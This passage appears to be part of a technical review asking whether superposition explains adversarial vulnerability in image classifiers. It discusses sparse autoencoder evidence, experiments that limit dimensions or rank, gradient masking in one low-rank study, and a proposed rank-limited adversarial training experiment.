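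The same work gives a reason why κ cannot measure superposition. Two networks, A and B, can each represent three classes in a plane, with the first two classes along perpendicular axes. The third class lies along (1, 1)/√2 in A, halfway between the positive axes, and along (1, −1)/√2 in B. The strongest attack from the first class to the second does not change inputs for the third class in A but changes them strongly in B. Yet if the three patterns vary independently and equally, both networks have eigenvalues in the ratio 2 to 1, and therefore the same κ, participation ratio and effective rank.

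#### Evidence from image networks

Nobody can count the patterns in a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild a layer's output from a few directions chosen from a large set. They trained the autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. With the same number of directions per output, the autoencoders reconstructed the layer outputs of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition.

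They could not think of another explanation for the lower error. But adversarial training might simply make a layer's output more regular, for instance by removing weak variation that a few directions cannot capture. Reducing superposition directly in a real network would be a better test, but they had no way to do this.

In the last stage, clean images activated 126 of the learned directions on average, images after a one-step attack 128, and images after a PGD attack 351. This fits the idea that PGD combines many small effects, but a successful attack could also activate extra directions for other reasons.

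If narrow layers force more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, a deep, narrow network should be less robust than a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters and the same performance. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022, which is a further objection to the theory. A defender can answer that two networks with the same total number of units may have similar amounts of superposition overall, however those units are arranged. A critic can reply that information about the image has to pass through each layer, so a thin layer must carry more of it per unit. The disagreement depends on whether we count superposition in a single layer or in the whole network, and the theory leaves open which should determine robustness.

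Superposition in the last layer is an unlikely explanation for a CIFAR-10 network, because 512 dimensions are enough to give each of the ten classes its own. In the toy task, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts when every class had its own dimension. Their CIFAR-10 transformer also had ten dimensions for ten classes, but its accuracy was only 13.8% under PGD with a budget of 2/255. If interference causes most of that vulnerability, the interference must arise in earlier layers.

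### Experiments that limit the number of dimensions

The transformer experiment comes close to testing whether robustness needs more dimensions than clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a linear layer with 2 to 10 dimensions before the classifier and trained the whole network on clean CIFAR-10 images, using five random seeds per setting. They also tested accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise.

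| Dimensions | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy, 2/255 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Reducing the dimensions from ten to two lowered clean accuracy by 31.5 points and accuracy under attack by only 2.3. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that a general loss of capacity does not explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on corrupted images fell along with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack did not follow the same pattern. But these networks were not very robust to begin with, so the same limits might affect an adversarially trained network much more.

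Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, used a softer restriction, a penalty that pushes the features towards a low-dimensional subspace. They again trained only on clean images. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed at 95.4%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 rose from 31.0% to 78.5%.

That robust accuracy is not credible. It is higher than the best AutoAttack results from much larger, adversarially trained networks, and it barely fell, to 76.6%, when the budget grew to 20/255. Sanyal and colleagues also attacked the network with images built against an ordinary ResNet-50, which lowered its accuracy to 56.8% at the smaller budget and 20.6% at the larger one. An attacker who knows the network could use the same images, so a direct attack should lower accuracy at least as much. PGD did not, so the penalty must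 have masked the gradients that PGD needed.

The ResNet-18 results do not have this problem, but the gains were smaller. Accuracy under the direct attack rose from 26.7% to 31.3% with the penalty on one layer and to 37.6% with it on two layers. The attack was probably weak, since stronger attacks reduce a standard network's accuracy to about zero.

Sanyal and colleagues also tried a hard limit, using a linear layer whose rank could not exceed 100. This network was about as vulnerable as an ordinary one and sometimes more so. They suggest that the low-rank layer blocked useful gradients early in training. The ordinary network's features already had an effective rank of about 10, so the limit itself should have barely constrained a standard network once it was trained. It could matter more for an adversarially trained network with a κ of 143.

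Other work reduces the rank of the images instead of the features. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on images whose pixel matrices had been compressed to a lower rank. This improved robustness to PGD on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, and it worked less well than adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) used low-rank descriptions of images to obtain stronger certified robustness, a guarantee that no change within the budget alters the prediction. Low-dimensional inputs can help robustness, but a network can still compute high-dimensional features from them.

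#### The missing experiment

A more decisive experiment would combine a limit on feature rank with adversarial training. It could use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and replace the final linear layer with two, one that reduces the 512 features to *r* dimensions and one that maps those to the classes. The experimenters would train networks with *r* set to 9, 12, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 512, using standard training, PGD adversarial training and TRADES at each value. They would keep the number of epochs, weight decay and images the same, and repeat each run with several random seeds. They would choose the best epoch on held-out images, then measure clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

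The important comparison is how much accuracy each network loses relative to its own result at *r* = 512. If, for example, the standard network lost one point of clean accuracy at *r* = 12 and the adversarially trained one lost ten points of robust accuracy, robust training would depend on extra dimensions. If both lost about one point, the 143 components would probably be a by-product.

This version can only test training, because the network with 512 dimensions always has an exact nine-dimensional equivalent. A loss of robustness at *r* = 9 or above therefore cannot come from a lack of expressive power. The experimenters could confirm this by converting the trained network to its nine-dimensional form and continuing adversarial training from there. If it stayed robust, the difficulty would be in reaching those weights from a random start.

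Testing whether the network itself needs more dimensions would require limiting them earlier, before further nonlinear layers. The third stage of a ResNet-18, for example, produces 256 channels at each position in the image. Two linear layers could reduce these to *r* channels and expand them back to 256 before the last stage. The control network would need the same two layers with *r* = 256, so that the added layers could not explain a difference. If lowering *r* reduced robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, that would suggest that robustness needs more dimensions at that stage. Gradually lowering *r* in an already robust network, with further training after each reduction, would help show whether the loss came from having too few dimensions or from a failure of training.
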